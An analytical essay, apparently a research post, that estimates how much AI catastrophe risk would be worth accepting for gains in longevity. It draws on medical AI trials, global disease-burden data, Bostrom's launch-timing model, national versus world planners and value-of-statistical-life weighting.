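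A planner who is unsure which side is right can weight the benefit by its probability. If AI has a 10 percent chance of halving the pace of aging and otherwise doesn't change mortality, the 40-year-old's cutoff at a 1 percent discount rate is 4 percent, down from 30 percent if the benefit were certain. For a 10 percent chance of stopping aging, the cutoff falls from 62 percent to 14 percent, so a small chance of stopping aging can justify about as much risk as a certain halving of mortality.

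### What trials of medical AI have found

AI has already helped design drugs that have done well in trials. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, tested the drug rentosertib against a disease that scars the lungs and is usually fatal. They randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. The volume of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 milliliters in the group that took the highest daily dose as a single dose, and fell by an average of 20 milliliters in the placebo group. But each group had only 17 or 18 people, the trial mainly tested safety, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether patients live longer.

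Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has got further in clinical trials. Its developers found it by combining molecular simulations with machine learning, and its current owner, Takeda, reported in December 2025 that the drug had succeeded in two late-stage trials. This is evidence that computational methods can produce useful medicines. It is weaker evidence that they can make people live much longer, because psoriasis seldom kills anyone directly and even complete success would do little to reduce mortality.

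Trials of AI in clinical care have been much larger. MASAI, a Swedish breast cancer screening trial of more than 105,000 women, compared radiologists reading mammograms with and without help from AI. In results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI were diagnosed with cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. These cancers are often ones that screening missed. The results showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, but the lower rate with AI could be due to chance. The trial did not test whether AI reduced deaths.

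Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 clinic visits in Nairobi. Clinicians who had an AI assistant made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those who did not. Later, 3.8 percent of their patients said they felt no better, compared with 4.3 percent of the other clinicians' patients, but this difference was not statistically significant. Most people who visit a clinic recover anyway, so even a large fall in errors may have little effect on the average patient.

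One trial did find fewer deaths. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested a system in Taiwan that reads recordings of the heart's electrical activity and warns doctors about patients at high risk of dying. Among 15,965 patients, 3.6 percent of those whose doctors received the warnings died within 90 days, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. After adjustment for time, the death rate was 17 percent lower with the warnings, though the reduction could plausibly be as small as 1 percent or as large as 30 percent.

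This result shows that AI can save lives with treatments that already exist. But it applies to hospital patients over three months, not to a whole population over a lifetime. Even if AI lowered death rates by 17 percent at every age, US men would gain only about two years of life expectancy. None of these trials comes close to testing the assumption that AI could halve mortality.

### How long it takes to prove that a treatment works

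Even if AI systems just short of superintelligence invented treatments quickly, they might not soon reduce death rates. Bostrom points out that many treatments need extensive clinical trials, and then more time to reach enough people to affect global mortality. The same delay could follow the launch of superintelligence, although in his model, mortality falls at the moment of launch.

Amodei accepts that trials are slow but thinks much of the delay comes from drugs that barely work, because small effects are hard to detect. The arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose a trial enrolls 10,000 men aged 65, whose baseline death rates follow the formula, and gives half of them a new drug. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 380 deaths to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drug that cuts mortality by a quarter, which would take nearly three years. If the drug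 halved mortality, 65 deaths would be enough, and the trial could finish in about seven months.

A drug that slowed aging would be much harder to test. Suppose it made death rates climb half as fast from the day people began taking it. The treated and untreated groups would start with the same death rate, and after two years the treated group's rate would be only 8 percent lower. The same trial would need about seven years to detect the difference. Researchers could look for earlier signs in blood or tissue, but they would first have to establish that these signs predict longer life. Only a drug that made people younger would lower death rates quickly enough for a trial to detect the effect in months.

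Such delays make little difference to the cutoff if the treatment would never exist without AI. If the 40-year-old's mortality halves ten years after the AI arrives instead of immediately, his cutoff falls only from 13 to 12 percent at a 1 percent discount rate, because most of the benefit comes late in life. Delays matter more if other research would eventually produce the same treatment, because they shorten AI's head start.

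### If longer lives would come anyway

The mortality-only cutoff is much lower when AI only speeds up a gain that would have come later anyway. With Jones's numbers, the cutoff for halving mortality falls from 25 percent to 8.2 percent if the same improvement would come in 20 years without AI, and to 2.4 percent if it would come in 5. If it would take 20 years without AI, and 10 years with AI because of testing and distribution, the cutoff is about 4 percent.

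The next table compares these figures with the risks that two US men should accept when death rates rise with age. All the figures use a 1 percent discount rate.

| When mortality would halve without AI | Jones's constant death rate | Man aged 40 | Man aged 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 25% | 13.3% | 22.8% |
| In 20 years | 8.2% | 3.1% | 16.6% |
| In 5 years | 2.4% | 0.5% | 3.9% |

A 40-year-old has little to gain from a five-year head start because he will very probably survive the wait. *The effect of the COVID-19 pandemic on life expectancy in the USA* finds a similar difference between young and old for temporary changes in mortality. Three years at the high death rates of 2021 would shorten a newborn's life expectancy by 0.01 years and an 80-year-old's by 0.20 years, even though the 80-year-old has far fewer years left to lose.

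However much a treatment extends life, getting it sooner cannot justify a catastrophe risk higher than the chance of dying during the wait, if quality of life does not improve. Over five years, that chance is 1.1 percent for the 40-year-old and 8.7 percent for the 65-year-old. The very high cutoffs for radical life extension therefore apply only if people would otherwise wait decades for it or never get it.

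A critic in the online discussion of Bostrom's paper complained that it models many rates of safety progress but never estimates how likely biotechnology is to extend lives greatly in the next 20 to 40 years without superintelligence. Bostrom replied to another reader that progress in longevity medicine has so far been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He gave no probability for this, but saw it as a further reason to pause late instead of early.

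The missing probability can be included by averaging the cutoffs for each possible future, weighted by how likely each future is. If there is a 50 percent chance that mortality would halve in 20 years without AI, and otherwise it never would, the 40-year-old's cutoff is about 8 percent. If that chance is 90 percent, the cutoff is about 4 percent. Someone who shares Olshansky's doubts about ordinary medicine would use a low probability and get a higher cutoff, but those doubts are also a reason to question how much AI could achieve.

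As the critic acknowledged, Bostrom models what happens if mortality falls before the launch. In his extreme case, death rates drop to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as superintelligence is ready to deploy. A pause then causes no extra deaths from aging, and the remaining reasons to launch are impatience and the hope of a better life. The best pauses become only moderately longer with a 3 percent discount rate, but can become very long with a 1.5 percent rate, especially when the initial risk is high.

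Bostrom attributes the small effect at 3 percent partly to the discount rate and partly to the assumption that most safety progress comes soon after the system is ready. The effect is larger in his simpler timing model, where safety improves steadily. The table below assumes that safety improves by 10 percent a year and that life becomes twice as good after the launch.

| Discount rate | Risk at launch, 2.5% mortality | Risk at launch, 0.07% mortality | Wait from a 50% risk, 2.5% mortality | Wait from a 50% risk, 0.07% mortality |
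|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.9% | 0.3% | 9 years | 47 years |
| 1.5% | 22.1% | 6.5% | 8 years | 19 years |
| 3% | 24.7% | 11.3% | 7 years | 14 years |

If people stop dying of old age, the optimal wait at least doubles even at the highest of these discount rates, and the risk at launch falls by more than half. The critic is therefore right that the analysis should estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, as well as test its effects.

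An expected breakthrough can change the best decision before it arrives. Bostrom gives the example of people who become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI with fewer deaths than in 10 years at today's death rates. They would face about 5 years at today's rates and 45 at a tenth of them, equivalent to 9.5 years at today's rates.

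Mortality could also rise before the launch. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise is more likely than a sudden fall, because nearly superintelligent systems could help people make biological weapons or destabilize politics well before new medicines get through trials. He finds that doubling the death rate to 5 percent a year would shorten the best pause only modestly. The comparison with waiting for a cure fits this case less well, because some of the extra danger would come from AI itself, and stricter control of the weaker systems could reduce it without launching the stronger one.

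## Where the world's disease burden lies and what would reduce it

Halving death rates adds only about eight years to an American man's life, because few American men die young. In the poorest countries many people die as children or young adults, so better medicine could add far more years to their lives. How much AI could help them depends on their countries' share of the world's *disease burden* and on why they lack treatments that already exist elsewhere.

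Disease burden means healthy life lost to illness and early death. Researchers usually measure it in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to one lost year of healthy life. The world's disease burden in 2023 was about 2.8 billion DALYs, or roughly a third of a year for every person alive.

### Deaths by country income

The World Bank sorts countries into four groups by average income. The populations and birth and death rates used for the table come from the Population Reference Bureau's *2021 World Population Data Sheet* (2021). The 2023 figures in the last two columns come from *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases* (Ashwin, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The numbers of deaths are approximate because they are rounded rates multiplied by population or births.

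| Income group | People (millions) | Deaths per 1,000 people | Deaths a year (millions) | Infant deaths a year (millions) | Life expectancy | Chance of dying before 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 686 | 7 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 64.5 | 43% |
| Lower-middle | 3,377 | 7 | 23.6 | 2.6 | 68.3 | 36% |
| Upper-middle | 2,527 | 8 | 20.2 | 0.3 | 75.2 | 24% |
| High | 1,216 | 10 | 12.2 | 0.05 | 80.2 | 19% |

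Nearly three-quarters of the world's deaths occur in lower-middle-income and upper-middle-income countries, which include India and China. Low-income countries have 9 percent of the world's people and 8 percent of its deaths.

The claim is closer to the truth for children. Low-income countries have about 29 percent of infant deaths, more than three times their share of world population. Deaths before the age of five in these countries fell from 2.41 million in 1994 to 1.46 million in 2020, according to United Nations estimates reproduced in IndexMundi's *Low income*. But lower-middle-income countries still have about twice as many infant deaths as low-income countries, because they have three times as many births.

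A country's income is also an imprecise guide to its health. Nigeria had the lowest life expectancy in the world in 2023, at 54.5 years, yet the World Bank classed it as lower-middle-income. Tunisia was also in that group, but its life expectancy was 76.5 years, above the average for upper-middle-income countries. A planner trying to help the people most likely to die young would have to look beyond the low-income group.

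### Why death rates can be lower in poor countries

The table shows that people in low-income countries are more than twice as likely as those in high-income countries to die before 70, yet their annual death rate is lower because their populations are younger. In low-income countries, 42 percent of people are under 15 and 3 percent are 65 or older, compared with 16 and 19 percent in high-income countries. Our World in Data's *Death rate* explains that if two countries have similar mortality at each age, the one with the older population will report the higher death rate.

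Continents show the same pattern. In estimates for 2026 from *All countries*, a data table from the French demographic institute INED, Africa has 7.5 deaths per 1,000 people and Europe has 11.4, although Europeans live 15 years longer on average.

One way to remove the effect of age is to assume that births and death rates stay constant until the age mix stops changing. The yearly death rate is then 1 divided by life expectancy, which gives 15.5 per 1,000 in low-income countries and 12.5 in high-income ones. The poorer group now has the higher rate, as it should, but the difference still looks small because everyone dies eventually and the groups differ mainly in when.

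Average age at death exaggerates in the other direction. In sub-Saharan Africa in 2023, it was 38.0 for women and 35.6 for men, compared with 80.9 and 74.8 in the high-income region, according to *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*. The African figures are far below life expectancy at birth because young children, who face some of the highest risks, make up such a large share of the population.

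A planner who counts deaths would measure the harm of a short delay in launching AI by the crude death rate, which is about 7 per 1,000 people a year in low-income countries and about 10 in high-income ones. A planner who counts lost years of life would give more weight to deaths in poor countries, because a child who dies of malaria loses several decades, while an 85-year-old who dies of heart failure loses only a few years.

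All these figures depend on incomplete records. Most deaths worldwide are not registered with a usable cause, according to WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026), so researchers fill the gaps with surveys and models. Revisions can be large. The 2023 edition of the Global Burden of Disease estimates put mortality in sub-Saharan Africa 87 percent higher among 5- to 14-year-olds, on average across countries, than the 2021 edition had, and 13 percent lower among people over 50.

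### Who has more years left to live

Age also affects how much people would lose in an extinction. Bostrom says that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though they are younger. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest nations. The gap in average remaining years is much narrower, but he says it "does not close, let alone reverse". He therefore rejects the idea that people in poor countries have more years to lose and so more reason to want a later launch of superintelligence.

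*World Population Prospects 2024*, the UN Population Division's current estimates, provides data to check this. The last column below shows the average remaining life expectancy of everyone alive in each country.

| Country | Share under 15 | Share 65 or older | Years left at 15 | Years left at 65 | Average years left, all ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niger | 51% | 3% | 51 | 13 | 46 |
| Mali | 47% | 3% | 51 | 13 | 45 |
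| Italy | 12% | 24% | 69 | 21 | 40 |
| Japan | 11% | 30% | 70 | 22 | 39 |

The gap does reverse for these countries. At any given age, people in Niger and Mali have fewer years left than people in Italy and Japan. But half of Niger's people are children, and a child in Niger can expect to have more years left than a middle-aged person in Japan.

The averages are approximate. They are based on the UN's remaining life expectancies at birth and at ages 15, 65 and 80, with linear interpolation between those ages, and on an assumed average age among people aged 15 to 64 of about 31 in the African countries and 42 in the other two. The figures for Niger and Mali use life expectancies for Western Africa as a whole, which are slightly lower than either country's, so the true averages there are probably a little higher. The difference between rich and poor populations is smaller when the rich population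 is younger or the poor one is less healthy. The same method gives an average of about 44 remaining years for Western Africa, which includes Nigeria, and 43 for North America.

UN life expectancies also assume that death rates will stay at today's levels. Bostrom concedes that poor countries may catch up somewhat within the lifetimes of their current residents. That would give people in Niger more remaining years and make his claim even less accurate.

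The correction changes the risk cutoff modestly. If superintelligence gave everyone 20 more years, the cutoff without discounting would be 30 percent for the average person in Niger and 34 percent in Japan. If it gave everyone 1,400 years, the cutoff would be about 97 percent in both countries.

It matters more for Bostrom's argument that giving extra weight to the worst-off favors an earlier launch, partly because poorer people can expect to die sooner. On these figures, the average person in Niger can expect to die later than the average person in Japan. The figures don't affect his other reason, which is that people whose lives are hard have less to lose from a gamble and more to gain from the abundance that might follow.

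### What existing medicine could prevent

In the poorest countries, the leading causes of lost life are still mostly diseases that rich countries have brought under control. Ashwin and colleagues sort 304 diseases and injuries by the age at which they do the most harm. The "infant" group, which includes malaria, measles, whooping cough, tetanus and respiratory infections, accounts for the largest share of the current burden in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, while diseases of aging, such as heart disease and dementia, account for most of the burden in richer countries.

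According to UN figures, if nobody in Western Africa died before the age of 15, life expectancy there would rise by 7.7 years, from 58.3 to 65.9. In Japan the same change would add about three months. If nobody in Western Africa died before 65, life expectancy there would reach nearly 78, even with no improvement in the health of old people.

Most of that gain doesn't require new science. A newborn in a low-income country in 2023 had a 67 percent chance of reaching 65. Ashwin and colleagues put the chance at 75 percent for a newborn in 1973 in the countries that are now rich, before doctors had statins, modern scans or most of today's cancer drugs. The comparison isn't exact, since HIV had not yet spread in 1973 and low-income countries now have some medicines that nobody had then. But it suggests that clean water, food, vaccines, antibiotics and staffed clinics could do more for the poorest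 countries than the newest treatments.

If every country had the infant mortality rate of rich countries, about 4 deaths per 1,000 births, infant deaths would fall from about 4.2 million a year to 0.6 million, based on Population Reference Bureau figures. This gives a rough estimate of around 3.6 million preventable infant deaths a year. Medicine alone could not prevent all of them, because poverty, poor sanitation and mothers' ill health also contribute. The estimate leaves out older children and adults.

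Researchers with the Global Burden of Disease project attribute nearly half of the DALYs lost across all ages in 2023, 1.27 billion of 2.8 billion, to risks they can measure, such as high blood pressure, air pollution and smoking. Cheap drugs can reduce some of these risks, including high blood pressure, while others require changes outside medicine.

If people in Niger had Japan's death rates starting today, their average remaining life would rise from 46 years to about 65. If AI were the only way to achieve this, the gain would justify an extinction risk of up to 30 percent without discounting, nearly twice the 16 percent justified by halving the mortality of a 40-year-old American man. But Japan already has those death rates without superintelligence, so AI's only contribution would be to bring them to Niger sooner than people would without it.

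Life expectancy in low-income countries rose from 44.8 years in 1973 to 64.5 in 2023, twice the gain in high-income countries. If it kept rising at that pace, it would reach the present high-income level in about 40 years. Between 2010 and 2023, the burden of diarrheal diseases worldwide fell by 49 percent after adjusting for age, and the burdens of HIV and tuberculosis each fell by more than 40 percent.

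Further progress depends partly on money. Infant mortality in low-income countries fell from 47.9 per 1,000 births in 2019 to 42.8 in 2023, according to FRED's *Infant Mortality Rate for Low Income Countries*, which publishes World Bank data. With about 24 million births a year, that decline means roughly 120,000 fewer infant deaths annually, and cuts in health aid that reversed it would cause about as many extra deaths each year. The latest global figures cannot show how much harm recent cuts have done because, as Scientific American points out, the data in WHO's 2026 report end in 2024, before the United States reduced its funding for foreign aid and global health.

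### How long medicines take to reach the poor

An effective medicine can exist for decades before it reaches most of the people who need it. The United States licensed the first measles vaccine in 1963, but measles still caused 3.5 percent of the global disease burden in 1990. By 2023 its share had fallen to 0.45 percent. Tetanus vaccines are older, and tetanus fell from 0.86 percent of the burden to 0.04 percent over the same period. In 1990, most of the benefit these vaccines could bring was still to come, and achieving it required health workers, refrigerators and money more than further research.

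HIV treatment spread faster, but it still took years to reach poor countries. Rich countries began using combinations of drugs that control the virus in 1996. High prices kept these drugs out of most African clinics until generic versions and large donor programs arrived in the 2000s. Much of the benefit came later, since the 40 percent fall in the global burden of HIV happened after 2010. The new drugs were essential, but they did little for most of the people who were dying until lower prices and donor programs made them available.

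Such lags weaken the case for accepting extinction risk on behalf of the poor. A catastrophe would kill everyone at once, but a new treatment might reach Niger decades after it reached Japan. The table illustrates this for an AI that eventually halves mortality, using Jones's assumptions of 1 percent mortality and a 1 percent discount rate. The last column assumes that ordinary progress would produce the same gain in 40 years.

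| Years until AI's health gains reach a country | Cutoff if they would never come without AI | Cutoff if they would come in 40 years anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 14% |
| 10 | 21% | 10% |
| 20 | 18% | 6% |
| 30 | 15% | 3% |

If people would get the gain in 40 years without AI, a 20-year lag cuts the acceptable risk by more than half. The percentages are illustrative, but countries that wait longer for the benefits should accept less risk, all else equal.

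### What AI could add

AI could help most directly where good tools don't yet exist. The standard tuberculosis vaccine protects adults poorly, malaria vaccines prevent only some cases, and HIV has no vaccine. Better science can also remove some obstacles to delivery. For example, if a single dose of a vaccine gave strong, lasting protection, health workers would not have to find the same child several times.

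People in poor countries will also need treatments for old age. Ashwin and colleagues estimate how much healthy life a newborn can expect to lose to each group of diseases, at 2023 rates. In low-income countries, the loss from aging-related diseases is marginally larger than the loss from infant diseases (9.05 versus 9.03). Aging-related diseases rank second in the current burden there because these countries have few old people. Worldwide, eliminating aging-related diseases would raise life expectancy by 17.4 years, compared with 3.3 years for infant diseases.

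This is the best medical reason for someone in Niger to want frontier AI, because neither Japan nor anyone else can supply the treatments yet. But these treatments are less urgent than malaria drugs, which a sick child needs this week. Today's newborns will mostly face those diseases after 2080, so most of them could still benefit even if AI were delayed for a long time.

AI could also improve diagnosis where doctors are scarce, as the drop in clinicians' errors in the Nairobi trial suggests. A phone-based assistant could reach places where training enough doctors would take a generation. It would still have to send patients to someone with the right drugs, because correctly diagnosing a child's pneumonia does little good if the clinic has run out of antibiotics.

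AI might make delivery itself cheaper by predicting which clinics will run short of vaccines, helping health ministries find unvaccinated children, or handling nurses' paperwork. Much of this needs only modest AI. A planner could fund it now, along with vaccines, bed nets and HIV drugs, without risking extinction. Where delivery is the obstacle, the number of deaths in poor countries is a bad measure of how many lives faster frontier AI would save.

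Rich countries have had most of these tools for decades and have not paid to get them to everyone, so a planner has to compare AI with what people will actually do without it, not what they could do if they were more generous. If aid keeps shrinking, progress without AI will be slower than the 40-year projection suggests, and the cutoff will be higher. That strengthens the health argument for AI, but only if whoever controls the AI is willing to share its benefits with the people richer countries have neglected so far.

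### Higher incomes and more capable governments

AI might improve health in poor countries without inventing any medicine. If it made their economies grow faster, families could buy better food and housing, and governments could afford to hire nurses and build water systems. AI could also improve state capacity, meaning a government's ability to collect taxes, keep records and run public services.

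Faster economic growth could greatly lengthen lives in poor countries. The Population Reference Bureau puts average yearly income, adjusted for local prices, at $2,449 per person in low-income countries and $17,884 in upper-middle-income ones. Low-income countries would take a century to reach the higher figure at 2 percent growth, but 21 years at the 10 percent growth that Jones assumes with AI. Life expectancy is nearly 11 years higher in the richer group, so if health followed income, rapid growth alone would add more years than halving death rates adds for American men.

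However, higher income doesn't reliably bring better health. Tunisia and Nigeria were in the same income group in 2023, but their life expectancies differed by 22 years. Part of the association between income and health also comes from health raising income, since healthy people can work and learn more. Economic growth would help most if governments spent the proceeds on keeping children and young adults alive.

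AI-driven growth may also be slow to reach the poorest countries. In *AI Diffusion to Low-Middle Income Countries*, Andersson Lipcsey (2024) compared sixteen lower-middle-income countries with Sweden, Britain, France and Hungary, using measures of trade links, joint research and the exchange of knowledge between firms. The study found that AI was spreading more slowly in the poorer countries, though the gap was narrowing. It left out low-income countries because they lacked data, and it measured contact with AI, not its effect on incomes or health.

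Faster adoption of AI could also harm poorer countries. Andersson Lipcsey notes that they have more jobs that AI is likely to replace rather than make more productive, and less money to retrain workers who lose them. If automation also moved factories back to rich countries, a poor country could lose export jobs and the tax revenue that might have paid for its clinics, even if the world economy grew 10 percent a year.

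## Whether a planner for the whole world would accept more risk than a nation would

People in different countries could gain very different amounts from the same AI, but extinction would kill all of them. A nation that considers only its own people may therefore accept a different level of risk than a *world planner* would, meaning an imagined decision-maker who weighs the gains and losses of everyone on Earth.

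### The world cutoff as an average of national cutoffs

Let A be the total welfare of a nation's people without AI, and B their total welfare if the AI succeeds. The nation's risk cutoff is 1 − A/B. The world planner adds up both totals across all nations, so the world cutoff is

δ*(world) = 1 − (sum of A) / (sum of B)

Each nation's A equals its B multiplied by one minus its own cutoff. Substituting this into the formula gives

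δ*(world) = sum of [share of world B × national cutoff]

The world cutoff is therefore the average of the national cutoffs, weighted by each nation's share of world welfare if the AI succeeds. It must fall within the range from the lowest national cutoff to the highest. A world planner accepts more risk than the nation building the AI only if people elsewhere gain proportionally more, on average, than that nation's people.

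The number of people elsewhere does not by itself change the cutoff for acceptable risk. Counting seven billion foreigners adds seven billion possible deaths, but if they gain as much in proportion as people in the nation building AI, the total benefits and losses grow in the same proportion.

### Three ways the benefits could spread

Suppose the leading nation, which builds the AI, has one billion people and the rest of the world has seven billion. Suppose also that AI changes only mortality and that the effective discount rate is 1 percent. In the leading nation, mortality falls from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which gives the mortality-only cutoff of 25 percent. Mortality elsewhere starts at 0.8 percent. These starting rates are close to actual death rates in high-income countries and in the rest of the world, where populations are younger.

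If nobody outside the leading nation benefits, each of its people goes from 50 discounted years of life to 66.7, while everyone else stays at 55.6. The world total rises from 438.9 billion years to 455.6 billion, so the cutoff is 1 − 438.9/455.6, or 3.7 percent. The table also shows two cases in which other people benefit.

| Mortality outside the leading nation | Cutoff for people there | World cutoff | World planner's best wait |
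|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.8% | 0% | 3.7% | 34 years |
| Halves to 0.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% | 17 years |
| Falls to 0.2% | 33.3% | 32.5% | 14 years |

The last column applies Bostrom's timing model to the same people, with a catastrophe risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. The leading nation would wait 15 years if it considered only its own people. A world planner would launch about a year sooner than that if people elsewhere gained the most, two years later if their mortality halved, and almost two decades later if they gained nothing.

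Halving everyone's mortality leaves the world cutoff slightly below 25 percent, because halving a lower death rate adds proportionally less discounted life. The planner would accept more risk than the leading nation only if mortality elsewhere fell below 0.35 percent.

Delays in reaching other countries would also lower the risk that the planner would accept. In the most favorable case, the world cutoff would fall from 32.5 to 25.8 percent if the drop to 0.2 percent took 20 years to reach the other seven billion people. If the delay were longer than about 22 years, the planner would be more cautious than the leading nation. Many past medicines took decades to reach the poorest countries, so a large potential benefit there does not by itself show that the planner should accept more risk.

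### Keeping the benefits and exporting the risk

A common argument is that nations take too much risk with AI because they keep most of the benefits while exposing everyone else to the danger. This is right if the benefits stay within the nation. In the first case above, the leading nation would accept nearly seven times as much risk as the world planner. If the nation had 340 million people, about the population of the United States, its own cutoff would still be 25 percent, but the world cutoff would fall to 1.3 percent.

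Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but he treats this question as outside the scope of his paper. Andersson Lipcsey reviews research predicting that whoever controls the production of AI will gain the most from it, and will acquire economic and political power over countries that do not control it.

Unlike most harms that countries export, however, such as smoke that drifts across a border, human extinction would also kill the people of the nation that caused it. That is why the nation's cutoff is 25 percent and not 100 percent. From the planner's point of view, the nation's mistake is to ignore how much other people gain, which can lead it to accept too much risk or too little. If foreigners would gain more than its own citizens, a selfish nation would turn down risks that the world planner would accept.

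Rivalry can lead a nation to accept more risk than its own cutoff would allow. Suppose the risk is 40 percent, and the leading nation's people would each get 66.7 discounted years if their nation built the AI successfully, but 60 if a rival did.

- If nobody builds the AI, they can expect 50 discounted years.
- If their own nation builds it, they can expect 60 percent of 66.7, or 40.
- If only the rival builds it, they can expect 60 percent of 60, or 36.

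A nation that expects its rival to go ahead will therefore build the AI, although its people would be better off if nobody built it. It would do so even if its own system carried a risk as high as 46 percent. Growiec and Prettner describe similar pressure inside an economy, where firms that would prefer that people make decisions may have to leave those decisions to AI because their competitors have done so.

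An agreement not to build could solve this problem if each side could check that the other was complying. At a risk of 40 percent, neither side would want to cheat, because it would lower its people's expected years from 50 to 40. At a risk of 10 percent, cheating would raise them to 60. Bostrom warns that an international pause could tempt some parties to cheat. On these numbers, the temptation is strongest when the risk is below the national cutoff.

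If other countries gain nothing, the leading nation wants to build AI at catastrophe risks between 3.7 and 25 percent, while the world planner wants it to stop. Sharing the benefits would remove much of this conflict. If the nation could credibly promise to halve mortality everywhere, the world planner's cutoff would rise to 22.5 percent, and people elsewhere would have their own reason to accept some risk. Andersson Lipcsey recommends ways of redistributing the economic gains from AI, along with bilateral agreements to supplement global ones.

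### Valuing lives by what people can pay

So far the planner has counted a year of life equally wherever someone lives. Governments that compare the costs and benefits of a policy often instead use the value of a statistical life, which is lower where people have less money to give up for safety.

The value of a statistical life (VSL) varies widely between countries. The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, which combines evidence from 277 studies in 49 countries, gives an average of about $1 million in low- and middle-income countries and $7.1 million across the organization's mostly rich members. The OECD's companion chapter, *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, gives $8.5 million for the United States. For a policy that affects several countries, the chapter's default advice is to use each country's own value.

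Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, offer guidance on adjusting the value per statistical life for poorer countries. They start from a US value of $9.4 million, about 160 times yearly income per person. Their preferred method assumes that a 1 percent difference in income changes the value by about 1.5 percent, so the value falls faster than income. They set a minimum of 20 times yearly income, because people should be willing to pay at least what they expect to earn over the rest of their lives.

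Under this method, the value is about $670,000 in a country with an average income of $10,000, and about $21,000 in a country with an average income of $1,000. One American death then counts as much as 14 deaths in the first country or about 440 in the second.

Such figures are low because poor people have little money to spend on safety. The US value implies that an average American would pay $940 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. Someone who lives on $1,000 a year could not pay that and still eat. If a government forced poor people to pay as much for safety as Americans would, it would take money they need for more urgent things.

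The evidence is thin, though. Robinson and colleagues found only 26 usable studies from low- and middle-income countries, covering 15 countries, none of which is still in the low-income group. They excluded 12 results as implausibly high or low, and their method uses the average of the other 15 results, which is 1.5. The figure for a country with an income of $1,000 is therefore extrapolated from richer countries.

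Using these values in the planner's sum gives less weight both to the gains people in poor countries would get from AI and to their deaths in an extinction. If a life in the leading nation counts seven times as much as a life elsewhere, that nation's one billion people account for half of the loss if all eight billion people die. The next table shows the effect on the world cutoff, assuming for simplicity that the same ratio applies to each year of life.

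| Mortality outside the leading nation | Equal value | Leading nation counts 7 times | Leading nation counts 14 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.8% | 3.7% | 13.6% | 17.6% |
| Halves to 0.4% | 22.5% | 23.6% | 24.0% |
| Falls to 0.2% | 32.5% | 29.6% | 28.2% |

Every row moves toward 25 percent, the leading nation's own cutoff. At a ratio of 440 to 1, all three would be within half a percentage point of it. With national values, the planner therefore accepts more risk to poor people's lives when they gain nothing, and less risk for their sake when they gain the most.

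The practical reason for using national values concerns people spending their own money on their own safety. It does not apply here because in this calculation people risk years of life to gain years of life, and nobody has to buy anything.

The OECD allows exceptions to its default where a single value may be more appropriate, such as within a group like the European Union, where each country typically has one vote, or for problems like climate change that affect many countries. Extinction risk from AI is similar to climate change, since one country's decision affects people everywhere. But most climate studies still use national values, so a planner who values lives equally departs from common practice.

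A planner who values everyone's life equally doesn't need to choose a dollar figure, because the figure multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The world cutoff is the same whether the planner uses the OECD's global average of $2.7 million or the 2024 average of 3.76 million international dollars (a unit that adjusts for local prices) from Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, develops national values for the World Health Organization, but it says that because these values depend on income, analysts must also show how benefits and costs fall on different groups.

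Applying Jones's utility function to the whole world can undervalue poor people's lives in a way that is easy to miss. At a curvature of 2, the welfare of a year of life is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to the American average of $40,000. Welfare is therefore negative for anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year. Average income in low-income countries is $2,449, so the formula implies that most people there have lives worse than death and that their extinction would be an improvement. Jones fitted the function to Americans and did not use it this way. A world planner needs either a different function or a calculation based only on years of life.

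### Why the old, the sick and the poor might want AI sooner

A national average also hides differences between people within a country. Bostrom argues that the old and the sick should prefer an earlier launch of superintelligence because they have less time to wait for a safer one. He argues that the poor should also prefer an earlier launch because they have less to lose. Jones similarly expects the poor to accept larger gambles for higher living standards.

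Age has a large effect. The next table applies Bostrom's timing model to US men, using the death rates described earlier, which rise with age. The risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. A successful launch gives everyone 1,400 more years, and the men don't discount the future.

| Age today | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 19 years | 2.7% |
| 40 | 14 years | 4.6% |
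| 65 | 3 years | 14.6% |
| 80 | None | 20% |

An 80-year-old has about a 5 percent chance of dying in the next year, so he would launch immediately if the risk of catastrophe were below about 33 percent. A 30-year-old will very probably live through two decades of safety work. No launch date suits both, even if they agree about every fact and care only about themselves.

Bostrom then considers *prioritarianism*, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Extra money usually helps a poor person more, but a prioritarian would rather give a hundred dollars to a poor person even if a rich person needed it just as badly, perhaps to pay for a taxi home. Bostrom concludes that prioritarianism shortens the best wait before launch, since many of the worst-off people have reasons to want an early one.

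Giving priority to the worse off can raise or lower the risk a planner would accept, depending on whom the planner considers worse off. Suppose a population contains equal numbers of 40-year-old and 80-year-old men from the table. If the planner counts them equally, launching at once is best when the risk is below about 20 percent. If the 80-year-olds count double because they have less time left, the threshold rises to about 25 percent. If the 40-year-olds count double, it falls to 14 percent.

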